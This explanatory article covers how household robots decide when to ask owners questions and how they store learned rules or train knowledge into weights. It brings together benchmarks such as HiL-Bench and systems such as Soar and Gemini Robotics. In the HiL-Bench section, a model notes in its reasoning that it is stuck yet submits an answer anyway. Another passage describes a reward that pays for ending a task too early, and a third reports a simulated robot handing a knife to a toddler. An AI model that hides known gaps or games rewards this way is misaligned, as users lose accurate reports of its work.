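A robot can avoid some questions about preferences by learning from where the user has already put things. *TidyBot* (2023) gives a language model a list of objects, a list of places and a few examples of what went where. In one of its prompts, dried figs and macadamia nuts go in a plastic box, a protein bar and a chocolate bar go on a shelf, and vinegar and peanut oil go on the middle rack. The model summarises the pattern, and the robot uses the summary to place objects that aren't in the examples. If the summary were that nuts and dried fruit go in the box, the robot would put almonds there too.

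A few examples often fit more than one pattern. Suppose an owner moves a mug from the dish rack to the cupboard and a plate from the table to the dishwasher. The robot could infer that mugs go in the cupboard and plates in the dishwasher, or that anything from the rack goes in the cupboard and anything from the table goes in the dishwasher.

Under both rules, the next mug from the rack goes in the cupboard, so the robot doesn't need to ask about it. The rules give different answers for a mug on the table, so one question about that mug would show which rule is wrong. Ren and colleagues propose combining KnowNo with methods for finding the questions that reveal the most about a user's preferences.

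### Whether current models ask when they should

To ask a useful question, a model first has to detect that it lacks some information. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested that ability on computer work rather than robots. They took 300 tasks in software engineering and SQL database queries, and in each they removed three to five details or made them ambiguous or contradictory. The models could question a simulated person, which supplied a detail only if asked about it.

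The table shows the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts, followed by the quality of the questions. Each cell lists the SQL figure first, then the software figure.

| Model | Complete information | Had to decide when to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
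| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

The models could do most of the work when they had the information but did badly when they had to ask for it. The scores fell so far partly because a model had to resolve every gap to complete a task, so moderately good judgement about each question can still produce poor results on the whole task. If a model asks about each of four gaps with a probability of 61%, independently, it finds all four in $0.61^4$, or 14%, of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, close to Claude Opus 4.6's actual score of 39% on SQL.

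The GPT models tended to continue with a wrong assumption without detecting a gap. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. On SQL, Gemini found many of the gaps but also asked many broad or irrelevant questions.

Most gaps also became visible only after work began. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see only the description of an SQL task, not the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. A robot that asked all its questions at the start would have a similar problem, since it may learn that a cupboard is full only after opening it.

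Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) put the best result at around 30% when models had to ask, compared with 80–90% when they had complete information. By early December, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed 79.7 for Meta's Muse Wonder, 77.3 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard doesn't name its measure, but nearly all the scores match whole numbers out of 300 tasks, so they are probably completion rates. Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher there than in the original study, so the test conditions may have changed. Even so, the newest models score about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard.

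Training a model to ask questions can improve the questions it asks. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on how many of the gaps it had found. On new SQL tasks, the F1 score for its questions rose from 18% to 46%. Training on either SQL or software tasks also improved questions on the other, which suggests that part of the skill is general. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

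A robot must judge when to ask a person for help while it is carrying out a task. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer benchmark than ASIMOV-2.0. The benchmark tests whether a model that directs a robot by calling other programs refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores for it, and Google DeepMind puts its evaluations of uncertainty in a separate safety report.

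There is some evidence that results from text don't carry over to robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would fail in a home. But a model that misunderstands the room may also fail to notice that it needs to ask, so high scores on HiL-Bench are weak evidence that a household robot would ask when it should.

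### The cost of a question

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* argues that the value of asking for help should be weighed against the response time and the burden on the person. A simple rule does this by comparing the cost of a question with the expected cost of a mistake. If the robot's best option is right with probability $p$, it should ask when

$$(1-p) \times \text{cost of a mistake} > \text{cost of a question}$$

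Suppose a question takes ten seconds of the owner's time. If a mug on the wrong shelf takes a minute to move, the robot should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 17%. If putting a dirty mug in the cupboard means the owner spends ten minutes rewashing the clean ones, the robot should ask when that chance is above about 1.7%.

This rule needs a reliable value for $p$, but a model that reports a confidence of 0.55 may not be right 55% of the time. KnowNo doesn't need reliable confidences, but it applies one error rate to all mistakes, whether the result is a moved mug or a damaged microwave. A builder could set a lower error rate for cases where a mistake would do more harm, but would need separate calibration examples of those cases to guarantee that rate.

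The burden also depends on how many questions the robot asks in one session. At the rate KnowNo asked in the office kitchen, a robot with 35 objects to put away would ask about 23 of them. In its kitchen test, STARS greatly reduced how many words the person had to say but still asked 51 questions. Someone who has answered "yes" 20 times may do so again without paying attention, which would undermine the assumption that the person's answers are correct.

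Robots can ask fewer questions by asking about several objects together. For example, "Are the dishes on the counter dirty?" could replace a separate question about every plate and mug. One wrong answer would then affect all of them, so this works best when the objects share the same history.

The robot also needs a safe default for when nobody answers. It can leave a clean mug in the dish rack until its owner comes home, but it can't wait that long for an answer about a pan on a hot stove.

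## Keeping the knowledge: stored rules or trained weights

A robot that has asked its owner where the mug goes needs to keep the answer and the steps it worked out, so that it doesn't have to ask again. Some builders have the robot store rules, facts or short programs that people can read. Others train a model on robot movements until the knowledge is part of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

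### How Soar turns a search into a rule

Soar's developers use the word chunking for the way an agent saves the result of a simulated search as a rule. As *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains, the new rule combines the rules that fired during the simulation, so the agent can skip the impasse and the reasoning next time. Soar takes the rule's conditions from the facts about the original situation that the reasoning used. For the mug, the result might be:

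*If the goal is to have the mug in the closed cupboard, the mug is in the rack, the cupboard is closed and the hand is empty, then open the cupboard before picking up the mug.*

The colour of the mug isn't in the rule because the simulation never used it.

After the agent had learned the kitchen task using STARS and a person's answers, Kirk and colleagues gave it the same task again. The first run had used about 138,000 language-model tokens and 127 words from the person. The second used two words from the person, "tidy kitchen", and no language-model queries. The agent met every condition, and it did equally well on its second attempts at the grocery and office tasks.

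These second trials show that the agent kept what it had learned, but not how well the rules would work in another kitchen.

### Keeping a rule out of the wrong kitchen

Chunking can't include a condition the agent never considered. The owner's "yes" to putting the mug in the cupboard applied to one household, where the rack normally holds clean dishes. A rule that sends every mug in a rack to a cupboard would also apply in a neighbour's kitchen, or to a dirty mug a guest had left there.

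| Condition | For the mug | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tidying the kitchen | The robot clears away mugs that its owner has just set out for guests |
| Object | In the rack, and clean if the robot can tell | A dirty mug goes in with the clean ones |
| Surroundings | Cupboard closed, hand empty | The robot tries to open a door that is already open |
| Body | One gripper | A two-armed robot follows an order it doesn't need |
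| Household | This owner's kitchen | The robot takes a neighbour's mugs off their hooks |

Too many conditions cause the opposite problem. If the rule also mentions the bowl that happened to be beside the mug, it will rarely apply, and the robot will have to ask again. It helps to store general and local knowledge separately, so that a robot moved to a new home can keep "put each object in its usual place" and drop "this owner's mugs go in the cupboard."

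*Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes an earlier way of finding the right conditions. A Soar agent called Instructo-Soar learned from instructions by working out why each one helped in the situation where the teacher gave it, a method called situated explanation. This suits physical rules, since the agent can explain why its hand must be empty. It is less useful for preferences, because reasoning about cupboards won't reveal whether the owner wants only the mugs there or the glasses too. The robot may therefore have to ask how widely an answer applies.

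### Having a language model write the rules

Chunking starts from knowledge that the agent already has. Zhu and Simmons (2024), in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, instead had GPT-4 write the rules for a simulated kitchen robot that could hold one object at a time. They supplied only a list of task types, such as finding or slicing an object. The agent then learned each type as follows:

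1. It tries the task with the rules it has. If none applies, or if it is going round in circles, GPT-4 chooses an action and states its purpose.
2. GPT-4 writes a rule in English for that situation and replaces the particulars with general terms. "Egg", for example, becomes "object".
3. A separate prompt has GPT-4 turn the English rule into Python code.
4. The program replays the rule on the situation that prompted it. If the rule's conditions don't hold there, the code is faulty.
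5. Once the agent can do the task using only its rules, GPT-4 reviews them all. It can edit or remove any rule, and it writes a description of what counts as finishing the task.

The replay mostly catches code that doesn't fit the agent's interface. The review checks for needless conditions, which GPT-4 can add because it is given many facts that happen to be true at the time.

Rules can also have too few conditions. One such rule was to pick up an object whenever the object was in view and the gripper was empty. The robot would put the object in the right place, see it there and pick it up again. The agent detects such loops and queries GPT-4 for another action.

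When several rules apply, the agent favours those that have led quickly to the end of a task. Each time a rule contributes to finishing one, the agent updates the rule's utility:

$$U_{\text{new}} = \frac{N\,U_{\text{old}} + 0.95^{\Delta t}}{N+1}$$

$N$ is the number of times the agent has used the rule, and $\Delta t$ is the time between using it and finishing. A rule used four steps before the end gets 0.81, and one used at the end gets 1. Rules that only led the robot round a loop get nothing.

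The agent chooses each rule with probability proportional to $e^U$, so it only mildly favors rules with higher utility. Given a good rule with utility 0.9 and a useless one with utility 0, it would still pick the useless one 29% of the time. The agent also earns the reward when it *decides* that it has finished, so a rule that ends the task too early still earns the full reward.

The agent learned 27 rules in one kitchen. Zhu and Simmons then tested it in another kitchen on 15 tasks of each type and compared it with an agent that used GPT-4 to choose every action. Each cell gives the number of successes, then the average number of tokens.

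| Task | GPT-4 chooses every action | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 14 of 15 / 54,754 | 15 of 15 / 917 |
| Slice an object | 15 of 15 / 102,807 | 15 of 15 / 0 |
| Clear the countertops | 15 of 15 / 18,925 | 15 of 15 / 0 |

The single failure occurred because GPT-4 treated "mug" and "cup" as the same thing and stopped searching before it had looked in the sink, where the mug was. The agent with learned rules completed 12 of the 15 searches without querying GPT-4. It needed help only when the object wasn't in the kitchen, a situation missing from its training.

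The token counts exclude the tokens used to learn the rules. Each query took about 5,000 tokens and each rule at least three queries, so learning the 27 rules probably took 400,000 tokens or more. The other agent used about that many on seven or eight searches, so a robot that does the same chores every day would soon save more tokens than it used for learning.

A learned rule can also make a robot repeat an inefficient choice. One of GPT-4's rules had the robot put each object from the countertop in an empty container, so it looked for a new cabinet every time. It took 46% more steps than the agent that chose each action afresh, which put several objects in one cabinet.

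The success rates come from easy conditions. The simulator labelled nearby objects correctly, and the robot knew where the large containers were. Clearing the countertops counted as a success if the objects had moved somewhere else, whether or not an owner would want them there.

### A library of programs

Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, stores whole programs instead of rules. It plays the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write a program for each new task. Voyager runs the program and sends any errors and game messages back to GPT-4 for another attempt. A separate GPT-4 query checks whether the task is complete. If the check passes, Voyager adds the program to its skill library with a short description. For later tasks, it retrieves programs with similar descriptions, which GPT-4 can use as parts of longer programs. Without the library, Voyager's progress tended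 to level off.

A kitchen robot could build up programs for opening cupboards and putting things away in the same way. But choosing a program by similar wording is less reliable than checking a list of conditions. A search for "put away the mug on the table" might retrieve the program for the mug in the rack, because the two descriptions are alike. The program could check the mug's location, if GPT-4 had included that check. Failed attempts are also less of a problem in Minecraft, where they leave no physical mess.

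*STAR* (2025), a robot system unrelated to STARS, keeps successful plans in a knowledge graph. If a plan needs changing, the system displays the correction and merges it with the graph. Merging avoids duplicate entries and reduces later queries to the language model.

### Correcting a stored mistake

Once the robot saves an answer, it doesn't ask again, so people lose a chance to catch a mistake. If a distracted owner says "yes" to putting mugs in a drawer, the robot will put them there every day. The second-trial result would then be a drawback, because the robot would repeat the mistake exactly.

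Soar is especially vulnerable to this because it can use a rule after learning it once. ACT-R, a similar architecture, has to learn a rule several times before using it. This protects it somewhat against one-off errors, but not against errors the language model makes every time.

Zhu and Simmons' agent also stores general facts after a single query. When it first needs to know whether eggs usually go in the fridge, it queries GPT-4 and keeps the answer for other tasks and kitchens. Zhu and Simmons note that most American households keep eggs in the fridge. Many people in Europe keep them in a cupboard. The rule "look where the object is usually kept" would still work there, but a robot using the stored fact would look in the wrong place first.

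Correcting a fact doesn't necessarily correct the rules the agent built from it. Suppose the agent wrongly believed it could open the cupboard with a full hand, and chunking saved a rule to pick up the mug first. Later the agent learns that its hand must be empty to open the cupboard. The old rule still fires, and because it lets the agent skip the simulation, the agent never uses the corrected fact.

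To find and undo such mistakes, the robot needs a record of where each piece of knowledge came from. For the mug, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | A mug in the dish rack belongs in the cupboard |
| Proposed by | A language model, with its version and the date |
| Confirmed by | The owner, with one "yes" |
| Learned with | One gripper, in this kitchen |
| Used since | 14 times; the owner moved the mug afterwards twice |
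| Rules built from it | Open the cupboard before picking up the mug |

The 14 uses show that the robot can reach the cupboard, but they are weak evidence that the owner wants the mug there. The two times the owner moved the mug are more informative and would be a good reason to ask again. It also makes sense to retest the physical rules when the robot gets a new gripper and to recheck the preferences when it gets a new owner.

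If the retest fails, the robot should withdraw the entry along with every rule that depended on it. Sometimes it only has to narrow the entry. An owner who says "not when it's dirty" has added a condition, although the robot can't apply it unless it can tell when something is dirty.

### Putting the knowledge in the weights

A vision-language-action model can keep task knowledge in its trained weights, without an explicit task model. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned about objects and language from the web, and train it further on recorded robot movements. Given a camera image and the instruction "put the mug in the cupboard", the model then outputs movements for the robot's joints. It may open the door first because the robots in its training examples did, but it has no written rule that the door must be open.

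This approach suits knowledge that is hard to put into words. Zhu and Simmons acknowledge that their method only works for decisions that people can describe, which rules out skills such as sculpting. Like sculpting, gripping a wet mug by its rim is probably harder to describe than choosing a cupboard.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. According to Parada, it can control a whole humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2. When it was told to put a watering can in a green bin on a bottom shelf, the robot walked to a table, picked up the can and carried it to the shelves. A smaller version that runs on the robot can adapt to a new two-armed body within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

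Gemini Robotics 2 had uneven results with hands. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in, and 40% for a task with a ziplock bag. Two-fingered grippers did better, with 74.2% on general picking and placing and 89.6% on precise insertion.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version on 10 November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. The table gives some of the success rates from *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese news report on the release.

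| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are large gains for just over three months, but the zeros need careful interpretation. Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so the November comparison probably used a different robot or a harder version of the task. Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which is hard to reconcile with folding trousers correctly 40% of the time. The cup task is the closest to the mug example, and the robot still failed it one time in four.

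The model has also run on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials or how long they lasted. The job required a few weeks of extra training. If the 96% refers to single brackets and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time.

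### How much knowledge survives robot training

The weights of a vision-language model may store information about where mugs go, but training the model on robot movements changes those same weights. Researchers call the resulting loss of knowledge catastrophic forgetting.

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from RT-2, a vision-language-action model that Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, a small version succeeded 42% of the time when it started from a model pretrained on web data, and 9% when it learned from robot data alone. For a larger version, continuing to include web data during robot training raised success from 52% to 63%. Pretraining helped a lot, and mixing in web data seems to have preserved more of the benefit. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence went further with knowledge insulation,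 which keeps the part of the model that generates movements from altering the pretrained part during training.

These tests measure what the robot does, which can differ from the knowledge the model retains. A model could correctly answer a question about where mugs go and still send the arm somewhere else. The trained models in Fu and colleagues' tests almost always failed when the instruction named a different object to move, though that change requires very little general knowledge. To distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to act on it, researchers would have to ask the same questions before and after robot training, then check whether the robot's actions match its answers. The July announcement of Gemini Robotics 2 includes no such comparison.

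### Comparing the two approaches

| | Stored rules, facts and programs | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | None of their own; they call skills that somebody has built | Good on some tasks, poor on others, improving quickly |
| Breadth | New objects and rooms, if the conditions are right | Hundreds of tasks, with uneven results |
| Inspection | A person can read each entry | Mostly by watching what the robot does |
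| Correction | Edit one entry and whatever depends on it | Collect examples, retrain, then retest other tasks |
| Cost | Building the skills and checking the rules; repeats need few or no queries | Demonstrations and training; the model runs throughout every task |

Trained weights are the better place to store knowledge of how to move. Google DeepMind (2025) found that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer movements learned on one robot to another without special training for each robot. A rule about opening cupboards can also transfer, but only to robots that already have a skill for opening them.

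Stored rules are easier to inspect and correct than trained weights. An owner who wants the mugs on hooks can change one entry. With a vision-language-action model, the owner can repeat the preference in every instruction, but storing it permanently in the weights takes more training, which could also change where the robot puts the glasses.

Developers are making this kind of training faster. According to 智东西, Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general models, builds simulated copies of real scenes where Gemini Robotics 2.5 can train. It also analyses videos of failed tasks to identify possible causes, then tests possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. Google DeepMind can also change some behaviour without retraining. A mechanism that steers the robot's movements away from hazards as it works raised safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people.

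The older approach, storing rules, is still good enough for many employers. According to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, the large majority of today's industrial robots follow scripts or a remote operator. A script is the simplest kind of stored knowledge, and it works well as long as the parts stay in the same place.

### One model directing another

A builder can combine the approaches by having a reasoning model choose the steps and a vision-language-action model carry them out. Google DeepMind's robots work this way, with Gemini Robotics ER 2 planning the steps and checking the results. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, an ER model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

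Tracking progress matters because an action model often fails. Suppose each of the mug's four steps succeeds 75% of the time, the rate for moving the hanging cup. Without retries, the robot completes all four in $0.75^4$, or 32%, of attempts. If the reasoning model detects every failure and has the action model retry once, each step succeeds $1-0.25^2$, or about 94%, of the time, and the whole task succeeds 77% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent and that none of them breaks the mug.

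This division of labour leaves open where the robot keeps its task knowledge. If the reasoning model chooses the cupboard from its own training, it still needs another source for the owner's preference. In the project that Lindes and Skiker describe, a Soar agent instead controls the robot and queries a language model. The agent can use what it has already learned about the kitchen and query the language model only for what is missing. It could also direct an action model. The owner could then still read and change the stored rule that mugs from the rack go in the cupboard, while the action model's weights would determine how the robot grips them.
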